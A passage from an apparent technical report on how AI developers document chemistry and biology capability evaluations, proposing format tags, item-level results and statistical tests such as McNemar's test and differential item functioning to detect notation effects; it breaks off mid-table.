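STREAM covers the token budget most clearly, and the network's guide is clearest on the prompt template. An evaluator who followed both would record most of what a second evaluator needs to repeat a test written in ordinary prose. If the test included molecules or sequences, a reader without the logs would still have to guess the notation from one example.

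### What three developers disclosed in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately checked every criterion that applied, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams, who could object before publication.

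At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and 8 of those fully, but no report came close to that total for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for a single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

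All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no example items or full account of elicitation in any of them, and these are where a reader would be most likely to learn about the notation and the prompt template.

The finding means that a reader couldn't have rebuilt the conditions of these tests from the reports. The developers may still have disclosed something about their prompts, because a report has to include everything in a criterion's minimum to meet it even partly. A report that described the prompts but not the sampling would fail on elicitation.

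The Claude report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues use it to show why example items matter, since readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan, or what a good answer looked like. Readers also couldn't tell how the technical content was written. Each question is worth 3 percentage points, so four questions in a notation the model handles poorly could lower its score by 12 points.

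All three researchers also helped to write STREAM, so they may have been more inclined than others to favor its criteria. The developers hadn't seen the standard when they wrote their reports, so the results reflect their usual reporting practices rather than compliance with it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little for a useful comparison. Later reports may well include more.

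### When the name stays and the format changes

ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench. For the o3 report, OpenAI removed the options and had the model write its own answers, to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic". Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing this clearly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used ProtocolQA that spring, as part of their LAB-Bench results, so the name referred to two different tests in reports published within three months of each other.

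A calculation shows how much the options can matter. Suppose Model A can answer 40% of the questions correctly without guessing and Model B can answer 60%, and each picks at random among four options on the rest.

| | Open-ended | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points |

Guessing adds more points to the weaker model's score because that model has more questions left to guess. Changing the format therefore affects the two models' scores differently even if they read both formats equally well. If one developer reported Model B's open-ended score and another reported Model A's multiple-choice score, the gap would shrink to 5 points. Real models can often rule out some options, so their multiple-choice scores could be higher still. An open-ended test also needs a person or another model to judge the answers, which adds a source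 of error.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a less obvious case. The o3 report used a version in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. With five options, a random guess would be right 20% of the time in the first version. In the second there are 31 possible sets of answers, so it would be right about 3% of the time. Reed and colleagues put the results of both versions side by side:

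| | One answer (OpenAI's run) | All correct answers (SecureBio's run) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

OpenAI's report showed no progress from o1 to o3, while SecureBio measured an improvement of 9 points. A model-by-format interaction would explain the difference. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling at 59%, though this would be low for a multiple-choice test. Other possible explanations are that OpenAI used an early set of questions, which differed slightly from the final one, and that the two organisations may have prompted the models differently.

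Even a careful study of reporting can compare scores from different formats. The Gemini report included no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them to its chart from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat human experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But on the virology test, as they note in a caption, the experts answered the harder version and Gemini the easier one, so the comparison makes the model look better relative to the experts than it should.

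Evaluations that use the same benchmark can also give models different kinds of input. Anthropic's selection from LAB-Bench included questions about figures, and Google DeepMind's did not, so the two models' results are comparable only on the groups of questions that both companies used.

Version numbers would be an easy partial remedy. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends giving every version of a test a number such as 1.0.0 and raising the first digit after a significant change in design. Open-ended ProtocolQA would then be version 2.0.0, which would help readers distinguish its scores from those of the original. They would still need a description to find out what had changed.

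### Independent evaluators

An outside evaluator that tests several developers' models can use the same items and prompt template for all of them, which removes many of these problems. SecureBio assesses models for biological risk before their release, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and has added its own principles to keep its assessments independent and transparent.

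Independent evaluators may not see everything a closed model receives. They can publish every word they sent but may have to leave the table's rows for the chat template and the tokenizer blank.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with the US center on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached roughly 67%. Because Scale ran all the tests, differences between the models' scores are less likely to come from developers' different choices of wording.

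Notation could still affect the ranking, since some of the questions are about molecular design. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because Scale is keeping the questions private to stop developers from training on them. If Scale added a sentence on how the questions represent molecules and how many of the 600 include one, readers could judge how far the ranking might depend on notation without seeing any of the questions.

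## Format tags for each test item

Each test item needs a format tag, a machine-readable label that records its input format, so that readers can compare scores on items with SMILES strings to scores on the rest. Even if Scale said how many DualChem questions include a molecule, readers couldn't make this comparison without knowing which ones do.

None of the standards in the previous section requires format tags. The example below has nine fields, several of which evaluation software already records. Each field covers a detail that can change a score or help explain why it changed.

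| Field | Question it answers | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Notation and canonical form | In which system did the author write the technical content, and is it the standard spelling? | Once per item |
| Medium | Does the model get text, an image or a file? | Once per item |
| Answer format | Does the model pick an option, give a number or write a string, and which answers count as correct? | Once per item |
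| Prompt template | Exactly what wording surrounds the item? | Once per run |
| Chat template | Which markers and system message does the software add? | Once per run |
| Tokenizer | Which program, in which version, splits the text? | Once per run |
| Conversion tools | Can the model use software to translate the notation? | Once per run |
| Length | How many characters and tokens does the item have? | Characters once per item, tokens for every item in every run |
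| Truncation | Did a limit cut off the input or the answer? | For every item in every run |

The canonical form is the spelling a chemistry program picks when a molecule has several. Toluene can be written as `Cc1ccccc1` or `c1ccccc1C`, and RDKit picks the first. Other programs may use different rules, so the tag should name the program and its version.

The tag needs both a name and a hash for the prompt template. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Someone can edit the template without changing a name such as "chemistry-v2", but editing even one character changes the hash, so two evaluators can compare hashes to check that they used the same template.

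An item's properties stay the same whichever model the evaluator tests, while a run's properties depend on the model or the evaluator's setup. With 1,000 items and five models, an evaluator would need 1,000 item tags and five run tags. Software can fill in the separate token count and truncation record for each of the 5,000 combinations of item and model.

An evaluator can also change the item itself, as OpenAI did when it removed the answer options from every ProtocolQA question. Those questions would need new format tags, because a reader who saw the old ones would think the models had chosen from a list.

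### A complete record for a question about toluene

This record describes one harmless question and one run of a hypothetical Model A. The field names and the two shortened hashes are invented.

```json
{
  "item": {
    "question_id": "toluene-carbons",
    "item_id": "toluene-carbons-smiles",
    "text": "How many carbon atoms does this molecule have? Cc1ccccc1",
    "question_notation": [
      {"system": "SMILES", "canonical": true, "program": "RDKit 2025.09.1"}
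    ],
    "medium": "text",
    "characters": 56,
    "answer": {
      "form": "whole number",
      "notation": "none",
      "accepted": ["7", "seven"]
    }
  },
  "run": {
    "model": "Model A, version 1",
    "prompt_template": {
      "id": "chem-number-v1",
      "text": "Answer the following chemistry question with one whole number.\n{item}",
      "hash": "5d1c...e07a"
    },
    "chat_template": {"id": "model-a-chat-v2", "hash": "b94f...216c"},
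    "tokenizer": {"id": "model-a-bytes", "version": "1.0"},
    "conversion_tools": []
  },
  "item_in_run": {
    "item_tokens": 56,
    "input_tokens": 131,
    "input_truncated": false,
    "answer_truncated": false
  }
}
```

Model A's tokenizer turns every character into one token, so the 56-character item is 56 tokens long. The prompt template adds 63 tokens (62 characters and a line break) and the chat template adds 12, for a total of 131 tokens.

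Running the same test on Model B changes only the second and third parts of the record. For example, the toluene string would be one token instead of nine with the extended Llama 3 vocabulary.

An evaluator might also ask "How many carbon atoms does toluene have?" That version would need its own item record, with "common name" as the notation. Both versions would share the question ID "toluene-carbons", so software could find the pair and compare a model's answers.

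### Where the tags would fit in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, a shared file format from Batzner and colleagues, is the closest existing infrastructure. Each record describes one run of one model in five blocks. Four cover the whole run: who produced the results, which model they tested and how they accessed it, settings such as temperature, and the scores with an explanation of each measure. The fifth is an optional companion file with one line per item, which can hold the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score.

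The format has no dedicated field for notation, the chat template or the tokenizer. Contributors can't add one at the top level, because the format forbids top-level fields that its schema doesn't define. They can put extra information about an item under "metadata" and about a run under "additional details", but these sections accept any label. If one evaluator writes "notation: SMILES" and another writes "mol_format: smi", software won't match the two entries, even though they mean the same thing.

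A named field with a fixed list of values would solve this. Adding one is realistic because the project's maintainers can approve new fields without a full community review if the fields don't break existing records. Old results would be harder to tag, since nobody can edit a record after the project accepts it, and a contributor would have to submit a new record to replace it.

The companion file can store a hash of each question and its reference answer, which helps match items across models when ID numbers are unreliable. However, the SMILES version of the toluene question and the version that uses the compound's name have different hashes, so they look like unrelated questions. If both versions kept the same ID number, a reader could see that something had changed but would have to read the text to find out what.

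The format is still changing. In July 2026, the *Review summary* from the EvalEval Coalition, which maintains the format, listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. One commenter proposed a mandatory field for whether the evaluator used an API or ran the model locally, with room for details such as a special prompt template. Another noted that contributors who hadn't used a standard harness had entered many different things as the harness name. Free text in a notation field would probably be just as inconsistent.

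### How often people fill in the fields that exist

Adding fields doesn't help much if nobody fills them in. By May 2026, the Every Eval Ever database held more than 200,000 results in 31 source formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format's records included a given field and then averaged the 31 rates:

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source or dataset | 96% |
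| Identifier for the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 23% |

The platform figure looks much worse when every result counts equally, because 98% of results omit the platform or mark it as unknown. About 71% of the runs in the database come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often leave out such settings. The low rates therefore reflect what people publish, and the evaluators may have recorded more in their own logs.

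In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses the same database to check whether results come with the settings needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template, temperature and token limit. At least one necessary field was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the developers filled in 0.0% of the fields and the outside parties 16.6%. This is a bad sign for dangerous-capability evaluations, many of which only the developer can run.

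According to a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, Hugging Face's format for storing scores alongside a model requires only the dataset, the task and the value. The guide's example, for a mathematics test, gives the prompting method in an optional note, "8-shot CoT", meaning eight solved examples and written-out reasoning. A specialist can understand this note, but software could not interpret it reliably.

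Reuel and colleagues also point out that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Evaluators would probably neglect format tags too unless software produced most of them.

### What the harnesses already store

The extra work of adding tags would depend on what an evaluator's harness already saves. Batzner and colleagues wrote programs that convert logs from several harnesses, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect and EleutherAI's harness, into their format. The table shows what their descriptions of those programs list, though the logs may contain more.

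| Detail | Every Eval Ever | Inspect log | EleutherAI harness log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation and medium | No dedicated field; could go under item metadata | Only visible in the item itself | Only visible in the item itself |
| Answer format | Partly: options, reference answer and how the software extracted the answer | Options and reference answer | Options and reference answer |
| Prompt template | Has a field | Template | Each complete prompt and its hash |
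| Chat template | No dedicated field; could go under additional details | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tokenizer | No dedicated field; could go under additional details | Not listed | Not listed |
| Conversion tools | List of available tools | Tools and sandbox settings | Not listed |
| Length | Tokens in the whole input; characters can be counted from the prompt | Token use | Characters can be counted from the prompt |
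| Truncation | No dedicated field | Reason the answer stopped | Not listed |

Some of these entries are less useful because they combine the item with the rest of the input. The EleutherAI harness hashes each complete prompt, including the item, so the hash is different for every question. A reader can use it to check whether two evaluators sent the same prompt, but not whether they used the same template on different questions. The token count in Every Eval Ever also covers the whole input. For the toluene question, the count would be 131, and a reader couldn't tell that the item accounts for only 56 of those tokens.

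A list of tools can also be misleading. If a model can run commands on a computer, the list may include only "bash", the command program, even though the model's ability to convert a SMILES string depends on whether RDKit was installed on that computer. The sandbox settings in an Inspect log might show this, but a field for conversion tools would record it directly.

An evaluator who uses Inspect therefore already has much of the run tag. The name and version of the tokenizer and chat template stay the same for the whole run, so adding them takes a few minutes if the evaluator knows them. An outside evaluator often won't know them for a closed model, and the tag should then read "not disclosed" rather than "not recorded", because the evaluator can fix only a failure to record. In Every Eval Ever, the platform is not reported for 81% of runs and is given as unknown for another 18%, and in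 neither case can readers tell why the information is missing.

Tagging the notation takes the most work because someone has to look at each item. Tagging the roughly 2,400 questions in LAB-Bench would take about 20 hours at 30 seconds each. Software could do much of this. For example, every standard InChI string begins with "InChI=", and RDKit can check whether a string is valid SMILES. A person would still have to check the results, because `CCC` is propane in SMILES and three cysteines in a protein sequence. The test's maintainer needs to do this only once, and every developer who uses the test can reuse the tags.

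EleutherAI's harness provides data on individual items only if its sample log is available, so an evaluator who kept only the total score would have to run the test again.

### The case for keeping results by item

Tags are useful only alongside a record of how the model did on each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should release such records by default wherever law and ethics allow, including the items, test conditions, model responses and scores. To show this is feasible, they built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

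Jiang and colleagues' best example is a set of simple logic puzzles. In one, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. They grouped the puzzles by the pattern of models' scores on them and got three clusters. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles were in the third. The test was supposed to measure deduction, but the scores apparently depended partly on which animal a model tended to name, and a total score would have hidden this.

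The items in a chemistry test could cluster by notation in the same way. With format tags, software could check for that, so nobody would have to read hundreds of questions to find what they had in common.

Another of their measures, discrimination, could help identify items with a format problem. It is the correlation between models' scores on one item and their scores on the rest of the test. For one question in MMLU it was 0.84, so models that did well overall usually got it right. For two others it was close to zero or negative. Ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key can cause this, and a notation that some otherwise strong models read badly might too.

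These analyses need results from many models. Jiang and colleagues used 66 for MMLU and 72 for its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, but a developer may have run its private biology test on only a few of its own models. That would be too little data to find a notation problem this way, which is a good reason to record the notation from the start.

One objection to releasing test items is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Jiang and colleagues reply that evaluators can hold some items back, delay the release or restrict access to registered researchers. They also argue that public items are easier for developers to filter out of training data. Easier filtering helps only if developers want to filter, and a hazardous question would still be unsafe to publish. A tag reveals less than the question does, so a developer could tag the items in a private test without ever releasing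 them, though whether it should publish the tags is a separate question.

The other objection is the extra work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that converting, checking and storing the data takes effort, but they answer that models have already produced the responses, so nobody has to pay to generate them again. That is true if the evaluator kept the responses.

OpenEval suits item tags better than Every Eval Ever does because it stores each item once, with all the models' responses underneath, and separates the original item from the adapted input that a model received. Every Eval Ever gives each run its own companion file, which makes it better suited to run tags, but the tag for the toluene question would be repeated in every model's file and the copies could differ.

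Saving prompts, tool lists and token counts is thus existing practice, at least among people who use these harnesses. Jiang and colleagues have proposed that evaluators release results by item and keep the original question separate from the adapted one. Only the illustration has dedicated fields for notation, canonical form, conversion tools and truncated input, and only the illustration combines them with the other fields in one tag.

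### Items that are difficult to tag

Some items contain more than one notation. The question "Is `Cc1ccccc1` the same molecule as methylbenzene?" contains a SMILES string and an IUPAC name, and a model has to understand both. The notation field in the toluene record is therefore a list, and this item would have two entries. A single value such as "mixed" would be simpler, but it wouldn't distinguish this question from one that combines a protein sequence and a photograph.

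Deciding which tags an item needs can be hard. The descriptions in Raja and colleagues' matching task, for example, often include parts of systematic names, so an author might reasonably tag them as prose or as IUPAC names. A workable rule is to list every notation a model needs to read to answer the question, and to have two people tag a sample of the items separately to see how often they agree.

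An item tag can't fully describe the input format in cyber tasks where the model chooses what to read. Suppose a task asks what a small program does, and the folder contains both its C source code and the compiled file. Model A opens the source code, while Model B prints the compiled file in hexadecimal and gets the answer wrong. The item tag can list both forms, but only the log shows which one each model read. Every Eval Ever can store every tool call, so a script could extract the form each model read afterwards.

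The evaluator still couldn't conclude that hexadecimal caused Model B's failure. A weaker model may be more likely to overlook the source code, and might have failed even after reading it. To measure the effect of the format, the evaluator would have to test every model on two versions of the task, each with only one of the files.

In these tasks, the opening instruction may be 200 characters long, while the model goes on to read 200,000. The item tag can list the length of the instruction and the size of each file, and the run record can list the total number of tokens the model read. If the harness shortens long outputs, evaluators should note this in the run record, because a model that saw only the first part of a file may have missed the part it needed.

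Finally, a notation may appear only in the answer. "Write the SMILES string for toluene" contains no SMILES, so a tag that covered only the question would wrongly group it with items that use common names. GPT-5's results with SMILES and IUPAC names showed that reading and writing a notation are different skills, so the record for the toluene question has separate fields for the notation of the question and of the answer.

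For items answered with a SMILES string, the tag has to state how the harness compares answers. A model that writes `c1ccccc1C` has given a correct string for toluene, but a harness that accepts only `Cc1ccccc1` will mark it wrong. A harness that converts both strings to canonical form before comparing them will mark it correct.

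## Notation-sensitivity flags and scores reported by format

Format tags let an evaluator sort a test's items by notation, but to learn whether the notation changed the results, the evaluator has to give a model the same items in two notations. If the results differ by more than chance can easily explain, the evaluator can mark those items with a notation-sensitivity flag. The tags also let the evaluator report stratified scores, one for each group of items. These scores can show that one model leads another only because it answered easier items.

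### How a group of items earns a flag

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 harmless chemistry questions in both notation X and notation Y, keeps the rest of the input format the same, and gives both versions to two models.

| | Right in both | Right only in X | Right only in Y | Wrong in both | Score in X | Score in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 52 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 70% | 58% |
| Model 2 | 56 | 9 | 8 | 27 | 65% | 64% |

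McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two sets of results on the same items. It uses only the questions that a model got right in one notation and wrong in the other, because the rest don't show which notation is easier. Model 1 has 24 such questions, split 18 to 6. If the notation made no difference, each question would be as likely to favor X as Y, as in a coin toss. A split at least that uneven happens in about 2.3% of sets of 24 tosses, so the p-value is 0.023. This is below the customary limit of 0.05, so the questions get a flag for Model 1. Model 2's split of 9 to 8 is as even as 17 questions allow, so its p-value is 1.

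A small evaluation can produce a flag if enough of the changed results go in the same direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the significance test with 20 problems, where only one method was right on eight and only the other was right on one, giving a p-value of 0.04. But at least six results have to change, since five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06. In the 33-question biological weapons evaluation from the Claude Opus 4 report, six questions would be almost a fifth of the total.

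Large tests have the opposite problem, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) discusses two models that scored 0.46 points apart on a common-sense test of 10,042 questions. The exact version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.054 and a widely used approximation gave 0.049, so the gap was significant at the 0.05 level only under the approximation. Evaluators can avoid such flags by also requiring a minimum effect, such as 3 points, and publishing the effect with its interval.

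In the example, switching from X to Y lowered Model 1's score by 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21. It lowered Model 2's score by one point, but the interval runs from a gain of 7 to a loss of 9. Model 2 could therefore be fairly sensitive to notation too, even though it has no flag. A useful record would distinguish "tested, no effect found" from "not tested", and would give the models, the two notations and the number of questions that changed each way.

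When a dangerous-capability evaluation is flagged as notation-sensitive, the higher of the two format scores is the better guide to the danger, just as it is when scores differ between prompts. Choosing the higher score does, however, inflate the estimate slightly.

### Does the notation affect one model more than the other?

Model 1 leads Model 2 by 5 points in notation X and trails it by 6 in notation Y. Only Model 1 received a notation-sensitivity flag. Concluding that there is a model-by-format interaction, and that the notation decides which model is ahead, requires a direct test of the difference between the two models' notation effects. Finding an effect in one model and not in the other doesn't establish that difference.

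The effects are 12 points and 1 point, so the gap between them is 11 points. Kotawala's paper uses the variance of paired differences to calculate uncertainty, and the same method works here. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions right only in X and only in Y, and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of one model's effect is

√[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / √*n*

The standard error of the effect is 4.7 points for Model 1 and 4.1 for Model 2. If the two effects are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(4.7² + 4.1²), or about 6.2 points. The 95% interval is therefore plus or minus 12 points, which puts the gap between about −1 and 23. Model 1 is sensitive to notation, but the evaluator hasn't shown that it is more sensitive than Model 2.

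Treating the effects as independent is a simplification, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose all 9 questions that Model 2 got right only in X were among Model 1's 18, and all 6 that Model 1 got right only in Y were among Model 2's 8. The notation would then have affected the two models differently on just 11 questions, every time to Model 1's disadvantage in Y. The interval would shrink to about plus or minus 6, and the interaction would be clear. The table's totals would be the same with or without this overlap, so readers need the results for each item to tell whether it occurred.

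More questions would also help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 11-point gap, the evaluator would need about 260 questions if the effects were independent. Kotawala applied this 80% target to a public ranking based on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten didn't meet it. The number rose to 6 after a correction for the fact that models tend to do similarly well or badly on questions from the same subject. Chemistry tests need a similar correction if they contain several questions about each molecule, since a model that misreads a SMILES string may get every question about that molecule wrong.

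An evaluator can estimate the effects of model and format together with a logistic regression. This models the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If *p* is the chance of being right,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁·model + *β*₂·format + *β*₃·model·format

Here "model" is 1 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2, and "format" is 1 for notation Y and 0 for X. The coefficient *β*₂ is the effect of notation Y on Model 2, and *β*₃ is the additional effect on Model 1. In the example, switching to Y multiplies Model 2's odds by 0.96 and Model 1's by 0.59. The model-by-format term is the ratio of Model 1's multiplier to Model 2's, 0.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction. The basic regression treats all 400 answers as independent observations, which is wrong when the same question appears four times. The mixed models described below correct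 this.

### Why single items need more evidence

A flag on one question is much harder to justify. If Model 1 counts toluene's carbon atoms correctly from the name and incorrectly from the SMILES string, the notation may be the cause, or the model may have been lucky once. When Batzner and colleagues reran a factual benchmark, about 8% of the item scores changed although the notation had not.

The evaluator can repeat the question many times in each notation. The number of runs depends on how consistent the model is:

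| Chance of a right answer in X and in Y | Runs needed in each notation |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 4 |
| 100% and 0%, with a correction for testing 100 questions | 8 |
| 70% and 40%, for an 80% chance of detection | about 42 |

For 100 questions like the one in the last row, that is 8,400 answers from one model, before any correction for testing so many questions. All-or-nothing questions need far fewer answers, and they may be common. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, reports that in a test of general-purpose agents, many tasks were either always or never solved.

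Pooling information across tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five runs of each task to estimate how consistently models would succeed over 60 runs. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, calculating directly from each task's success rate gave an average error of 13.65 points. First estimating how success rates were distributed across all tasks reduced the error to 1.42 points. The gains on two other datasets were smaller but still large. Because these estimates describe a whole set of tasks, the approach would probably help more with group flags than with flags on individual items.

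The alternative is to run many models once each. An item that 40 of 100 models get right only with the name, and 5 only with the SMILES string, is clearly sensitive, even if some individual results are due to chance. Public benchmarks have enough results for this. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used results from 100 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 34,000 questions. Five models are too few to flag any item, because a flag requires at least six changes.

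### Differential item functioning

Educational testing has a long-established method for finding questions that are unfair to one group. A mathematics question about cricket scores might be harder for pupils who have never seen cricket, even if they are as good at mathematics as the others. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) defines differential item functioning (DIF) as people from different groups having unequal chances of answering an item correctly despite having the same ability. A difference between the groups' scores is not by itself DIF, because one group may know more mathematics.

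To apply this to notation, the evaluator treats each model as a test-taker and the two notations as the groups. For one item, the regression is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁·ability + *β*₂·notation + *β*₃·ability·notation

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) traces the logistic-regression test to Swaminathan and Rogers (1990). If only *β*₂ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning SMILES lowers the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for strong and weak models. If *β*₃ also differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, perhaps because strong models can read the SMILES string and weak ones can't. Classical DIF studies compare two groups of different people. Here the same models answer in both notations, so the analysis also has to account for repeated answers from each model.

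A differential item functioning (DIF) test finds items that the notation affects more than the others. When the evaluator estimates ability from those other items, the test can miss an effect that all the items share. If SMILES made every item harder by the same amount, all the models would look less able in SMILES and no item would stand out, even if every model's score fell by 10 points. McNemar's test on the whole group of items finds this shared effect.

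No one seems to have published a DIF study of chemical notation. The closest comparison is between languages, where the content also stays the same while its written form changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested just over 100 open models on each of two translated benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge. To put two languages on a common scale, they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was unusually hard or easy compared with its English version.

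On the mathematics benchmark, an average of 48.3% of the tested items were flagged, ranging from 34 to 63% by language. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the average was 31.8%, and Swahili had the highest rate at 69%. For flagged items, the shift was equivalent to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. These rates somewhat overstate the problem because they exclude the anchors, the quarter of items chosen for being the most stable. If none of the anchors has DIF, the flagged share of the whole mathematics benchmark is about 36%. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

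Translation changes every word of a question, while a change of notation may alter only one string, so notation could well produce fewer flags. The effect of translation varied from item to item, and the effect of notation probably does too. An average loss of 5 points in SMILES might come from a few molecules that models can't read, while many others cause no trouble. The evaluator could then rewrite those few items instead of discarding the notation.

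DIF tests can also compare developers. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability and still flagged items on which the two groups differed. Most of these flags disappeared when they matched the models separately for each type of request. This suggests that many flags came from combining different types of request in one score, although Stewart and colleagues say real differences between the developers within particular subjects remain possible.

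Something similar could happen in a chemistry test that mixes prose with SMILES strings. If one developer's models read SMILES better, matching models on total score would make many SMILES items look individually unfair. Matching them on their SMILES scores would remove most of those flags and show the evaluator that the difference applies to the SMILES items as a group.

A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) analysed 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests' designers had included on purpose. Whether sensitivity to SMILES is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. SMILES belongs in a test of whether a model can read structures in the form that chemical databases use, but difficulty with the notation can hide whether a model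 understands a reaction.

The general property that DIF violates is measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI systems with tests designed for people, gives a formal definition from Meredith in 1993. Let *X* be the test results, *ξ* the ability being measured and *g* the group. The test is invariant if, for every level of ability *y*,

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

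where *F* is the distribution of results. Once the ability is known, knowing the group adds nothing. With notation as the group, a model with a given knowledge of chemistry would have the same chance of each score in SMILES as with names. In weaker forms of invariance, the results need to reflect the ability equally strongly in both groups, but one group can score higher throughout.

Invariance can also fail because a test measures something different in one group. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. This could happen in a hazard test if a model recognised a substance only by its name and so refused only the questions that named it. A McNemar test on right and wrong answers alone would not detect this.

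### What mixed models add

A mixed model is a regression with extra terms for things that vary from item to item. The simplest version adds one term to the regression with the model-by-format coefficient:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁·model + *β*₂·format + *β*₃·model·format + *u*

The term *u*, called a random intercept, represents how easy each question is for all models. The analysis assumes that these values follow a bell curve and estimates its width. Since all four answers to a question share one value of *u*, the regression no longer treats them as unrelated. An evaluator should usually also let the format's effect vary between questions. Otherwise the analysis assumes that notation Y makes every question harder by the same factor, and the interval around the average effect may be too narrow.

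Researchers already use such regressions for other parts of the input. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of medical decisions after mass-casualty events, asked each model every question nine times, using three prompt types and three variations in syntax. Its regression had a model-by-prompt-type term and random effects for question and syntax. An evaluator could test for a notation effect by replacing prompt type with notation in the same formula.

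*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, uses mixed models to analyze the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind.

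This distinction affects what a notation flag means. Enough repeated runs would settle how the models perform on the 100 chemistry questions in the example, but reducing the remaining uncertainty about chemistry questions in general requires more questions. Decisions about hazards nearly always need the general result, since a person seeking help won't ask only the questions in the test. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

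The same analysis separates variation between questions from inconsistency on one question. NIST describes two groups of reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On judging whether logical arguments were valid, their scores varied less between questions, but they were less consistent on each one. An evaluator looking for notation effects would need more runs per question for the logic tasks and a wider range of questions for the table problems.

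Mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods in NIST's tests, but they rely on more assumptions, including that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that repeated runs of a question vary as independent coin tosses would. On agent tasks that models always or never solved, UK AISI found that its own regression fitted better when it allowed success rates to vary more than coin tosses would. NIST advises evaluators to state their assumptions, and a mixed model provides some ways to check them. An evaluator who publishes the four counts for each model, as in the table of the 100 chemistry questions, lets readers run McNemar's test without fitting a mixed model.

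### When a lead comes from the mix of items

Everything so far requires the same items in both notations. Published results rarely allow that, but if each developer reports scores by format, a reader can at least check whether two models faced a similar mix of items. Suppose Models A and B each answered 200 items from a test that contains both plain text and structure strings such as SMILES:

| | Plain-text items | Structure-string items | All 200 items | Both groups weighted equally |
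|---|---|---|---|---|
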